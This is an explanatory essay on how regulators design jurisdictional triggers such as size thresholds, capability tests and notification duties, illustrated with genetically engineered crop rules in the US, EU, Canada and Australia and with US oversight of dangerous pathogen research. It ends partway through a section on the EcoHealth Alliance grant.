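# How regulators have designed triggers for taking jurisdiction over emerging technologies

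## What a regulatory trigger is and how its errors are counted

A regulatory trigger is a fact that brings a product, activity or firm under a regulator's authority. It can be a weight, a sum of money, a filing, an accident or a test result. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe, for example, use a weight of 250 grams as a threshold for registering drones. The weight is the trigger, and registration is the duty it sets off. A government could change the duty alone by adding a pilot's exam, or the trigger alone by moving the threshold to 500 grams.

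Some triggers only inform the regulator that an activity exists and who is behind it, and the firm carries on as before. Others impose controls, so the firm must wait for approval, change its methods or stop. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, counts registration of frontier AI models, the most capable ones, as part of the infrastructure governments need to make and apply rules at all. Registration alone is a trigger of the first kind and leaves decisions about controls for later.

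Choosing a trigger is harder for emerging technologies. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) lists four reasons: information is scarce at first, the technology keeps changing, extreme outcomes are possible, and people react to the regulation itself.

Regulators use four main types of trigger:

- A notification duty obliges a firm to tell the regulator before or when it does something, whether or not harm has occurred. Companies planning a large merger file with the competition authorities before they close the deal.
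- An incident-based trigger operates only after a defined accident, injury or near miss, such as a crash involving an automated vehicle.
- A capability test depends on what a thing can do, as measured or reasonably expected. An AI model might come under a rule because it can help a novice build a weapon.
- A size threshold sits at a fixed amount of weight, tonnage, money or computation. A bank faces stricter supervision once its assets pass a set figure.

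Laws often combine these types. Most merger laws, for instance, require a filing only when the companies' turnover or assets or, in some countries, the value of the deal exceeds a set amount. A size threshold relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the risk the rule addresses. Size is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it may track the risk poorly. A capability test measures something closer to the risk but is harder to run.

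### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a case that the trigger covers but that does not pose the risk the rule is meant to address. A false negative is a case that poses that risk but that the trigger misses.

In an invented industry of 1,000 firms, 20 are dangerous. The regulator cannot tell which ones, so it sets a size threshold. The threshold catches 100 firms, including 12 of the dangerous ones. It misses the other 8, or 40% of the dangerous firms, and 88% of the firms it catches are harmless.

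An opponent of the rule would quote that second figure, which sounds damning. A supporter could answer that the rule covers only 88 of the industry's 980 harmless firms, about 9%. Both would be right. Dangerous firms make up 2% of the industry and 12% of the firms caught, so the threshold sorts firms usefully, but when dangerous firms are this rare, even a useful threshold catches mostly harmless ones.

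The table adds three other thresholds for the same industry, again with invented numbers. Each row down is a lower threshold.

| Firms caught | Dangerous firms caught | Dangerous firms missed | Harmless firms caught | Share of dangerous firms missed | Share of caught firms that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 14 | 24 | 70% | 80% |
| 100 | 12 | 8 | 88 | 40% | 88% |
| 300 | 18 | 2 | 282 | 10% | 94% |
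| 600 | 20 | 0 | 580 | 0% | 97% |

Lowering the threshold means missing fewer dangerous firms but capturing more harmless ones. To reduce both errors at once, the regulator needs a proxy that more clearly separates the two groups.

### Choosing the threshold

The standard rule is to choose the threshold *t* that makes this sum as small as possible:

(cost per false positive × number of false positives at *t*) + (cost per false negative × number of false negatives at *t*)

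Suppose that burdening a harmless firm does 1 unit of harm. Moving from the 100-firm threshold to the 300-firm threshold burdens 194 more harmless firms and catches 6 more dangerous ones, or about 32 false positives for each additional dangerous firm caught. The move is worthwhile if missing a dangerous firm does more than about 32 units of harm. Moving from 300 to 600 firms adds 298 false positives and catches the last 2 dangerous firms, so it is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous firm does more than 149 units of harm.

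Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, gives the general form of this reasoning, using signal detection theory, a statistical method for telling a signal from noise. At the best threshold,

how much more common a reading of *t* is among dangerous firms than among harmless ones = (harmless firms ÷ dangerous firms) × (cost per false positive ÷ cost per false negative)

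In the invented industry, the first ratio on the right is 980 ÷ 20, or 49. If a miss does 49 times as much harm as a false alarm, the right-hand side equals 1, and the regulator should catch any firm whose reading is at least as common among dangerous firms as among harmless ones. The right-hand side falls further if a miss does more harm than that, and rises if dangerous firms are rarer.

Tail risks, meaning rare outcomes with enormous harm, lower *t* because they raise the average cost of a miss. If an ordinary miss costs 20 units, the 100-firm threshold is the best of the four, with a total cost of 248. If each missed firm also has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a disaster costing 10,000 units, the average miss costs 120, and the 300-firm threshold becomes the best, at 522 against 1,048 for the 100-firm threshold. The regulator probably couldn't detect this change from its own records. With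 8 missed firms, there is about a 92% chance that none has caused a disaster, in which case a miss would still appear to cost 20.

The right threshold also depends on how heavy a duty the trigger imposes. Opening a file on a harmless firm burdens it much less than making it wait for approval, which argues for a lower threshold. But opening a file may also do less to stop a dangerous firm, which reduces the benefit of catching one. Kaivanto's full formula accounts for this by comparing the loss from each error with the loss from the right decision in the same case.

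Kaivanto finds that when the costs are very lopsided, a government should intervene or give permission at once, without waiting for better science. When they are less lopsided, the best policy is to "wait and monitor", and a trigger that only opens a file suits that policy well. Kaivanto doubts that anyone can credibly put numbers on these costs for AI foundation models, because the models are general-purpose.

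### Why real error rates are hard to know

The worked example assumes somebody knows which 20 firms are dangerous. In practice, people rarely observe the true risk and may still disagree about it decades later.

The number of false positives depends heavily on how they are defined, as the best-known attempt to count them shows. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), a chapter written for the European Environment Agency, reviewed 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. It accepted four as false positives: the 1976 US swine flu campaign, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern leaf corn blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to involve real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) had already argued that an earlier version of the count used questionable criteria to label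 many highly uncertain risks as real.

The count of four false positives is best read as a minimum. Hansen and Tickner required "high confidence" in the evidence of no harm, so they did not count undecided cases as false positives. They also excluded decisions merely to study a risk further, so an unnecessary investigation would not count. 4 out of 88 is not an error rate for regulation in general, because the 88 were a collection of complaints rather than a sample of rules.

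Deterrence also distorts the count. Suppose that half of the 12 dangerous firms above the threshold clean up their operations once they face supervision. An auditor who arrives afterwards finds 6 dangerous firms among the 100 and concludes that 94% of the rule's targets are harmless, although six of those 94 firms are harmless only because of the rule. Harm caused by firms below the threshold may go unrecorded because nobody inspects them.

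Firms also change their behaviour to stay outside a rule. This shows up as bunching, an unusual concentration of firms or products just below a threshold. Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and a health and safety committee. Garicano, LeLarge and Van Reenen (2013), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, counted 416 French manufacturing firms with exactly 49 employees and 160 with exactly 50. From the shape of this bunching, they estimated that the laws burden firms about as much as a 1.3-percentage-point rise in labour costs, if wages are free to adjust. *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity* reports similar bunching near the emissions threshold in California's carbon market.

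Bunching can raise the number of false negatives without any firm breaking the law. If 5 of the 12 dangerous firms in the example shrink to just below the line and stay dangerous, the share missed rises from 40% to 65%. Where harm grows with output, though, a firm that cuts its output does less harm. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, shows that the incentive to shrink can be too weak as well as too strong. Kaplow also warns that exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of the harm, partly because the exemption draws harmful activity towards them. The paper adds that in some cases it is best to have no exemption, however high the cost of compliance.

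### Rules, standards and timing

Legal scholars call the two errors over-inclusion, where a rule covers conduct outside its purpose, and under-inclusion, where it leaves out conduct it was meant to cover. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) treated both as drawbacks of precise rules, to be weighed against the benefits of precision.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, gives an example of each. In 2011 Nevada defined "autonomous vehicle" so broadly that its new law covered ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal the law and start again. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which put royalties on digital recorders, was too narrow and was obsolete within six years. Its definition of a digital musical recording excluded anything on a computer hard drive, so a federal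 appeals court held that the Act did not cover an early MP3 player.

One way to avoid such misfits is to write the law less precisely and let someone judge each case. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, called a law a rule if its content is set before anyone acts, and a standard if a court or agency sets its content afterwards, when applying it. A list of substances that nobody may release into the water supply is a rule, and a ban on releasing "hazardous" substances is a standard. A size threshold is therefore a rule, while a trigger that depends on what a product could "reasonably" be expected to do is closer to a standard.

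Rules take more work to write than standards, because somebody has to do the studies first, but less work to follow and enforce. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997) explains that rules therefore suit frequent activities, while standards suit rare and varied ones. By that reasoning, a weight limit makes sense for hundreds of thousands of drone owners, but a fixed number makes less sense for a handful of companies that each do something unusual. Kaplow also cautions that each case supplies only one data point, so commissioning a study at the start may be a more efficient way to learn the same thing than waiting for cases to come up. This caution applies with some force to incident-based triggers, because each data point is an accident.

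In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a government can still steer a technology but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", because industries and habits have grown up around the technology. Collingridge also proposed remedies, such as keeping several technical options open and favouring decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers who cite the dilemma tend to neglect these remedies.

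The dilemma is also more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that compares the dilemma with some forty years of experience, finds that governments have coped well when a new technology does harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant. They have also coped with nuclear power and civil aviation, where the risks were hard to calculate but a small number of competent operators could build in layers of precaution. They have done worse with newly discovered kinds of harm and with loosely defined technologies, a group in which the article includes artificial intelligence. Attempts to regulate a loosely defined technology as one thing tend to be over- and under-inclusive.

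Different types of trigger take effect at different points on Collingridge's timeline. A regulator who waits for incidents has good evidence but acts late. A notification duty gives the regulator information while the technology is still easy to control, though it also produces many filings about harmless things.

Even a well-chosen proxy can stop serving its purpose over time. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the government raised the threshold as ordinary computers improved, to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 85,000 million by the end of 2000. By then buyers could link cheap unrestricted machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, yet the government kept the measure until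 2006. The paper predicts that limits based on the computation used to train an AI model will fail in both directions, because cheaper computing will push harmless models over the limit and better algorithms will keep capable ones under it.

Its suggested remedies are to state a rule's purpose in the text, review the proxy regularly and update it fast. Some updates have been fast. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the chipmaker Nvidia modified its products to fit under the limits, and a year later the Commerce Department extended the ban to the modified chips. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, is sceptical of relying on such repairs. It argues that replacing each failed measure treats the failure as a local technical fault, when measures in general degrade under pressure to score well on them. Firms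 that must follow a rule also can't plan as far ahead if it changes often. Kaplow grants that the prospect of change makes a rule less valuable, but argues that guidance can still be worth having even if it lasts only until the next revision.

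## Genetically engineered crops, regulated by method or by trait

Governments chose different triggers for regulating genetically engineered crops, which allows a fairly direct comparison. A process-based trigger depends on the method used to make a plant, such as inserting DNA in a laboratory. A product-based trigger depends on the properties of the finished plant, such as tolerance to a weedkiller. The European Union chose a process-based trigger and Canada a product-based one. The United States said it would regulate products, then adopted a trigger that in practice depended on the method.

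### The plant-pest trigger in the United States

In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided engineered products among existing agencies under existing laws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) became responsible for pesticides, including those produced by plants, the Food and Drug Administration for food and feed, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) for risks to plant health. A central principle was that agencies should regulate products by their characteristics and risks, regardless of how they were made.

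USDA had no law about engineered plants, so in 1987 its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) used laws against plant pests (organisms such as insects, fungi and bacteria that injure plants) to write a rule, 7 CFR part 340. Under the rule, an engineered organism is a "regulated article" if a plant pest supplied the new DNA, received it or carried it into the recipient, or if APHIS has reason to believe that the engineered organism is itself a plant pest.

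A developer needs a permit before importing a regulated article, moving it between states or planting it outdoors. For organisms that meet certain criteria, a notification and a set of standard precautions are enough. A developer can end these duties by petitioning for "nonregulated status", but must show that the plant poses no plant pest risk, as USDA notes in its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026).

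The rule brought in most early engineered crops because of one bacterium:

1. *Agrobacterium tumefaciens* lives in soil and causes crown gall disease. It copies a piece of its own DNA into a plant's cells, which then grow into a tumour.
2. In the early 1980s biologists learned to remove the tumour-causing genes and put a gene of their choice in their place.
3. They let the altered bacterium infect plant tissue, killed the bacterium with antibiotics and grew whole plants from the cells that had taken up the new gene.
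4. The resulting plants had no disease. But a plant pest had carried the gene across, so each plant was a regulated article.

Some developers instead used a gene gun, which shoots DNA into cells on tiny metal particles. Many still came under the rule because they switched on the new gene with DNA from the cauliflower mosaic virus, another plant pest.

Developers did not have to use that stretch of DNA. With a gene gun and DNA from harmless plants, they could make the same kind of crop without any plant pest. Genome editing widened this regulatory gap. Tools such as CRISPR cut a plant's DNA at a chosen place, and the cell's own repair can leave a small change with no foreign DNA.

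### What the US trigger caught

By September 2013, according to USDA's Economic Research Service, APHIS had received 145 petitions for nonregulated status and granted 96. To grant one, APHIS must conclude that the plant is unlikely to pose a greater plant pest risk than its ordinary counterpart, so all 96 were false positives by the rule's own measure. The other 49 included petitions that developers had withdrawn and others still awaiting a decision, so they can't all be counted as proven dangers.

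In *Movement of Certain Genetically Engineered Organisms* (2020), APHIS reported evidence from its evaluations that using a plant pest as a donor or carrier of DNA does not make the resulting plant a plant pest risk. The proxy had therefore been almost useless for identifying risk. In its 2026 request, USDA added that decades of reviews have revealed no materially different set of risks in engineered plants and microorganisms.

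The evidence is strong but has limits. If 3% of engineered plants were pest risks, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that 96 in a row were harmless. The petitions were also not a random sample, because developers usually petitioned after years of field trials under APHIS's conditions and had good reason to drop a plant that caused problems.

"Harmless" here also means only that a crop poses no plant pest harm. In 2013 a federal appeals court considered alfalfa engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Opponents feared that its genes would spread to other farmers' alfalfa and that growers would spray more weedkiller. The court held that neither was a plant pest harm, so APHIS had no power to go on regulating the crop. Anyone making a full count of false positives would have to decide whether the rule was meant to prevent such harms.

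APHIS still uses the same process for plants that few people would call dangerous. In October 2026 it cleared a marigold engineered to have red flowers (Bergeson, *APHIS Deregulates African Marigold Engineered to Produce Red Flowers*, 2026). It has also cleared a chestnut tree that a New York state college engineered to tolerate the blight that nearly wiped out the species (ISAAA, *USDA APHIS Deregulates Engineered American Chestnut for Blight Tolerance*, 2026).

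### What it missed

In 2010 Scotts Miracle-Gro, a lawn-care company, asked APHIS to confirm that part 340 did not cover its new Kentucky bluegrass. The company had engineered the grass to survive glyphosate, so that owners could spray a whole lawn and kill only the weeds. Kentucky bluegrass is not a plant pest, and Scotts had used a gene gun to insert DNA from other plants that were not pests. In July 2011 APHIS agreed that the grass lay outside the rule. It also rejected advocacy groups' request to list the grass as a noxious weed, which would have brought it under a different part of the law.

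The decision looked odd because APHIS was already regulating another Scotts grass with the same trait. That grass, a creeping bentgrass for golf courses, contained DNA from plant pests. A golf-course owner or neighbouring farmer would have had similar worries about either grass, but only the bentgrass needed a permit.

Other developers put the same question to APHIS through its "Am I Regulated?" procedure. In April 2016 APHIS replied to Yinong Yang, a plant pathologist at Pennsylvania State University who had used CRISPR to delete a few base pairs from a gene that makes white button mushrooms turn brown. The mushroom contained no foreign DNA and APHIS had no reason to think it was a plant pest, so Yang did not need a permit.

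Neither the bluegrass nor the mushroom is a clear false negative, because nobody showed that either one injured other plants. The mushroom seems to be a harmless product that the rule was right not to cover. APHIS gave better evidence of a gap in 2020, when it admitted that newer techniques, which use no plant pest, "may result in organisms that do pose a plant pest risk". The size of any such problem is hard to establish because "Am I Regulated?" inquiries are optional. A developer who is confident of the answer can go ahead without telling APHIS that the plant exists.

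The bentgrass caused more trouble than the bluegrass, even though the trigger had given APHIS jurisdiction over it. Scotts planted about 400 acres of it in central Oregon for a field trial under APHIS's rules. In 2004 EPA scientists reported that its pollen had fertilised other grasses as far as 21 kilometres away. Scotts agreed in 2007 to pay a civil penalty of $500,000 over its handling of the trials, and people later found the grass growing wild elsewhere in Oregon and in Idaho. APHIS granted it nonregulated status in 2017. A wider trigger would have made no difference, because the controls were at fault: the isolation distances were too short for a wind-pollinated grass.

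### The SECURE rule and its repeal

APHIS tried three times to redesign the plant-pest trigger. It proposed a new scope for part 340 in 2008 and withdrew the proposal in 2015. In January 2017 it proposed to assess each organism's risk first and to regulate only when the risk justified it. Many of the 203 comments called this proposal too burdensome, and APHIS withdrew it as well.

APHIS issued its third attempt in May 2020 and called it the SECURE rule, short for "Sustainable, Ecological, Consistent, Uniform, Responsible, Efficient". It was the first full revision since 1987. The rule exempted plants with certain kinds of genetic change:

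- insertions or deletions that arise when a cell repairs a cut in its DNA without a template to copy
- a swap of a single DNA letter for another
- a gene or gene variant already known in the same species, or in one that breeders can cross with it.

APHIS defended these exemptions by arguing that conventional breeding has a long record of safety with respect to plant pests, and that breeders could have produced the exempt changes conventionally, since they have long used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations. It also said there was no evidence that engineering a plant in itself adds plant pest risk. Some commenters replied that APHIS had not given the necessary scientific justification.

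USDA screened plants outside the exemptions for plant pest risk in a new process called a Regulatory Status Review. If the review found no plausible risk, the plant needed no permit. USDA reported that some reviews took about 41 days on average.

APHIS presented the rule as a shift from regulating by method to regulating by the organism's properties, but the exemptions depended instead on the type of change in the DNA. Type of change is also only a proxy for risk. Changing a single DNA base can have no effect, or it can make a crop tolerate a whole class of herbicides, and the exemption covered both kinds of change.

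The rule also let developers decide for themselves whether a plant was exempt. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, complained that most engineered and gene-edited plants would "escape any oversight". The National Grain and Feed Association, whose members sell to countries with stricter rules, warned of trade disruptions.

On December 2, 2024, a federal district court in California vacated the SECURE rule, restoring the previous rule. The court held that APHIS had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. In *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond reads the ruling as finding the rulemaking process deficient. If so, the ruling leaves open whether a better-argued version of the same trigger would survive.

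APHIS restarted the old procedures between January and March 2025. Clearances it issued under the SECURE rule remain valid, according to its *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, so two similar plants can now have different legal status depending on when APHIS issued its letters about them.

In May 2026 USDA asked the public whether it should keep distinguishing engineered organisms from conventional ones, and whether it could regulate engineered organisms under part 330, its general rule on plant pests. Most engineered crops are not pests, so they would presumably fall outside part 330. In a published comment, *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), the Weed Science Society of America urged USDA to keep part 340, its existing rule on engineered organisms, until the staff who run part 330 have a comparable science-based framework.

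In June 2026 APHIS also sent an interim rule to the White House budget office for review. Its planned exemptions include products that APHIS has already reviewed and deregulated, and plants and microbes that EPA already regulates (Chemical Facility Security News, *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB*, 2026). These exemptions would spare developers some repeat reviews but leave the plant-pest trigger in place. APHIS was still using the old process in November 2026, when it invited comments on a petition for an engineered corn (Bergeson, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*, 2026).

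### The European Union's process trigger

The EU's Directive 2001/18 requires developers to get authorisation before releasing an organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. The directive exempts mutagenesis, which means causing mutations and keeping the useful ones. In 2001, this was mostly done by treating seeds with radiation or chemicals.

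Genome editing also causes mutations, so breeders hoped the exemption covered it. In July 2018, in case C-528/16, the Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since the directive was adopted. A breeder therefore needed authorisation for a mutation made with CRISPR, but not for the identical mutation found among thousands of irradiated seedlings.

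The ruling was also hard to enforce. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) cite a report by the EU's network of GMO laboratories, which found that no analytical method can distinguish plants with identical DNA sequences, even if they were produced by different techniques. Port inspectors would have to rely on paperwork to determine which technique was used.

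The 2026 regulation creates two categories for plants made by targeted mutagenesis or by cisgenesis, the insertion of DNA that breeders could have introduced by crossing. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. They are exempt from nearly all the GMO rules, but organic farmers may not use them. Category 2 plants stay under the GMO rules, with a risk assessment adapted to each case. Plants with genes from species that cannot cross with the crop remain under the old law.

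A plant made by targeted mutagenesis can qualify for category 1 with deletions of any length, but each insertion or substitution may be no longer than 20 DNA letters. No protein-coding sequence may have more than three such changes. The plant may have at most 20 changes for each set of chromosomes, so bread wheat, which has six sets, may have three times as many changes as a plant with two.

These limits are a size threshold, with the weaknesses of any proxy. A breeder with 21 changes per chromosome set can leave one out to stay within the limit, and a plant does not become dangerous at the 21st change. The regulation lets the Commission amend the criteria if it publishes scientific evidence that they no longer reflect what happens in nature or in conventional breeding.

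The regulation also has a trigger based on traits. A plant cannot enter category 1 if its developer meant it to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticidal substance. A crop with a single-letter DNA change that makes it tolerate a herbicide was exempt under the SECURE rule but would go into category 2 in the EU.

Developers cannot classify their own plants. Before a field trial, they must send DNA sequence data to a national authority, which has 30 working days to report whether the plant qualifies. The Commission and other member states then have 20 days to object. If a plant has no decision before its first sale, the request goes to the European Food Safety Authority.

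EUbusiness, in *EU final go ahead to new GMO techniques for plants*, describes the reform as a shift towards regulating plants by their final genetic make-up. The shift is only partial, because the herbicide exclusion does not apply to a crop bred with chemicals to have the same tolerance. In *Submission on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026), Robinson, who co-directs the campaign group GMWatch, and Antoniou, a molecular geneticist, argue that the equivalence criteria are inadequate by themselves.

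The new rules entered into force on July 16, 2026 but will apply only from July 17, 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the GMO rules.

### Canada's novel traits and Australia's dealings

Canada regulates "plants with novel traits", meaning traits that are new to that species in Canada and could affect the environment. The breeding method does not matter, so the rule can cover conventionally bred plants. Canadian regulators have reviewed wheat, canola and lentils that breeders made herbicide-tolerant by mutagenesis, while APHIS has never regulated plants from conventional mutagenesis under part 340.

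The table compares four kinds of plant under each trigger.

| Plant | United States, late 2026 | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect-resistant maize made with *Agrobacterium* | Covered | Covered | Covered if the trait is novel |
| Herbicide-tolerant wheat from chemical mutagenesis | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the trait is novel |
| Disease-resistant plant with one small edit, made without a plant pest | Not covered | Covered until July 2028, then a check for category 1 | Covered if the trait is novel |
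| Herbicide-tolerant plant with one small edit, made without a plant pest | Not covered | Covered, before and after July 2028 | Covered if the trait is novel |

Canada's approach avoids the contradictions of the other two approaches, but it requires more judgment from breeders, who must decide whether a trait is new enough to trigger regulation. That makes it closer to a standard than a rule. Novelty is also a proxy for risk, since a new trait may be harmless and a familiar one, such as herbicide tolerance, may continue to cause problems.

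Australia went furthest in regulating by method. Its Gene Technology Act 2000 defines gene technology as any technique for modifying genes or other genetic material, with some exceptions. As Yusoff explains in *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, the Act covers "dealings" with modified organisms, including making, breeding and possessing them, so it applies from the first laboratory experiment. Dealings are unlawful unless they fall into a permitted class. Some need a licence from the Gene Technology Regulator, while lower-risk work can proceed as an exempt or notifiable dealing. The regulator does not weigh economic benefits at any stage of the risk analysis.

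Yusoff compares this Act with the EU's AI Act, classing the latter as product-triggered because it mainly takes effect when a finished system is about to enter the market. Yusoff argues that a broader process trigger would protect people better, since AI systems pass through many hands and their risks change along the way. For example, the risk category of an app that calculates fertility from body temperature can depend on whether it is intended for conception or contraception.

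That example counts against triggers that rely on a developer's stated purpose more than against product triggers in general, since the app's properties are the same whatever purpose the developer states. Australia has also had to narrow its broad definition. In 2019 the government excluded organisms whose edits arise when a cell repairs its own DNA without a template, much as APHIS did a year later.

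### The arguments for each trigger

A process trigger can take effect before anyone knows what a product will do, because researchers know whether they are using gene technology before there is a plant to test. An official review of Australia's scheme in 2018 kept the process trigger partly for this reason, finding that it allowed regulators to monitor products without a history of safe use. This argument was strongest in the 1980s, when regulators had little experience with engineered plants. It weakens as regulators review more plants and find them harmless, but the US trigger stayed the same as this evidence accumulated.

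Supporters of regulating by method also argue that engineering can cause unintended changes, which a list of traits would miss. APHIS responded in 2020 that the US National Research Council had found no hazards unique to engineering plants. Breeding with radiation or chemicals also causes unintended mutations, yet governments require no special review for most of the resulting crops. That is a good argument for treating the two methods alike, but it doesn't settle how strict the rules should be. Equal treatment can also mean reviewing conventional crops, as Canada's rule does.

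The main argument for a product trigger is that harm comes from traits. The recitals of the EU's own regulation support this, stating that growing herbicide-tolerant crops badly can breed resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique". However, it is difficult to choose the traits in advance. The EU list has only two, both familiar from decades of farming, and a plant with a new kind of harmful trait could qualify for category 1 if its edits were small enough. Canada's novelty test would be more likely to catch that plant, but it would also mean more reviews and less certainty for breeders.

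A process trigger has one use that doesn't depend on risk. Organic farmers, and grain exporters whose customers refuse engineered crops, need to know how a plant was made, and often only the developer can tell them because laboratory tests can't detect the method. This need supports a duty to disclose the method, which is a small burden for a harmless plant, but it doesn't justify years of safety review. The EU reform partly separates disclosure from safety review. It exempts category 1 plants from GMO risk assessment, but developers must still apply for that status, and the Commission must publish a summary of national authorities' decisions.

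## Dangerous pathogen research, regulated by lists and by expected effects

The United States uses two kinds of trigger for research on dangerous pathogens. The select-agent rules apply when a laboratory holds an organism on a government list, regardless of how the laboratory plans to use it. The dual-use and enhanced-pathogen policies apply when scientists can expect an experiment to have a dangerous result, such as a virus that spreads more easily. These policies are therefore a capability test, and they date from 2012, about a decade before AI developers began setting capability thresholds for their models.

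### The select-agent list

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) lists organisms and toxins that could severely threaten human health, and USDA lists those that threaten animals and plants. A laboratory must register before it possesses, uses or transfers a listed organism or toxin. Its staff undergo background checks, and inspectors review its safety and security plans. These duties come from a statute rather than from grant conditions, so they bind private laboratories too.

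Before listing an organism, CDC must assess how badly it harms people, how contagious it is and how well drugs and vaccines work against it. Laboratories don't have to repeat that assessment and only need to know which organisms they have, so the list is a rule in Kaplow's sense. The list can also be quite precise. CDC has listed the deadlier of two mpox strains but not the milder one behind the 2022 outbreak, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

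A list works less well for a new organism. CDC decided not to list SARS-CoV-2 during the COVID-19 pandemic. Listing it would have required clinics to report every positive patient sample and confined much vaccine and drug research to registered laboratories. The law lets CDC exempt people from these duties in an emergency, but only for 60 days.

In November 2021 CDC listed certain hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 and the 2003 SARS virus, after an official at a research institution voluntarily told the programme about planned work. Without that disclosure, CDC might not have known that the list had a gap.

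### The "reasonably anticipated" test

The 2012 policy for federal agencies and the 2014 policy for research institutions dealt with "dual use research of concern", meaning legitimate research whose results someone could misuse. They combined a list with a test of effects:

1. The work had to involve one of 15 agents and toxins, all of them also select agents.
2. It had to produce, or be "reasonably anticipated" to produce, one of seven effects, such as making the agent easier to transmit or harder to treat.
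3. Someone had to be able to misapply the results directly, in a way that posed a significant threat to public health or national security.

Work that met all three conditions needed a plan for reducing the risk, which the funding agency had to approve.

In October 2014 the government also paused funding for experiments that scientists expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause ended in 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a review framework with no list of organisms. It required funding agencies to refer any proposal "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans, and it was "enhanced" if someone had increased either property. A departmental group then reviewed the proposal and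 made a recommendation, which the agency could reject.

In 2023 GAO concluded that HHS had no standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so agencies could interpret it differently and HHS could not be sure of seeing every relevant proposal. One expert told GAO that some people might read the phrase as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". HHS and CDC officials agreed that more clarity would help. Officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, called the criteria well defined, although NIH's infectious disease institute had written extra guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases.

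Both readings the expert described set a very high bar for a risk of this size. Suppose a needless review does 1 unit of harm and missing a dangerous experiment does 99. A review is then worthwhile if the chance of a dangerous result is above 1%. "More likely than not" would be the right threshold only if the two mistakes were equally harmful.

### Four referrals

HHS had reviewed three proposals under the framework by September 2022, all on influenza and all from the same NIH institute. By July 2025 it had reviewed four, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Three of the four were changed or cut back until HHS found them acceptable, and the fourth got no funding.

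The framework therefore seems to have caused few false positives, at least in the reviewers' opinion. Its false negatives are much harder to judge. Between December 2017 and June 2024, NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 projects a year involving agents on the dual-use list. Most of these would not be expected to produce a pandemic pathogen, so four referrals may be about right. But the departmental group could review only what the agencies sent it, and HHS did not publish the group's membership or explain how it applied its criteria. As of December 2025, HHS had not carried out GAO's recommendation to define the test.

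### The Boston University study

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a study of a hybrid they had made from two strains of SARS-CoV-2. The work fell outside all three federal policies. The select-agent list covered hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 and the 2003 SARS virus, but not hybrids of two SARS-CoV-2 strains. The dual-use policies did not list SARS-CoV-2. The 2017 framework applied only to proposals for HHS funding, and the university said it had paid for the experiments itself.

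The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work. But NIH grants had paid for some of the team's tools, and an NIH official complained that the team's applications and progress reports had not mentioned these experiments.

People also disagreed about whether the study had enhanced anything. The university stressed that the hybrid was less deadly to laboratory mice than the original virus, while critics pointed out that it was deadlier than the milder variant then circulating. The framework did not specify a baseline for judging enhancement.

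### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

EcoHealth Alliance, a US nonprofit, had an NIH grant to study the risk of bat coronaviruses spreading to people, and did part of the work with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. According to GAO, NIH decided that the 2017 framework did not apply because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect humans, so they did not count as potential pandemic pathogens, and because it did not expect the experiments to make them more dangerous to people. The first reason is somewhat circular, because the grant was meant to help find out how much of a threat such viruses posed.

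U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* questions how carefully NIH made such decisions. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group that sued NIH for its records.

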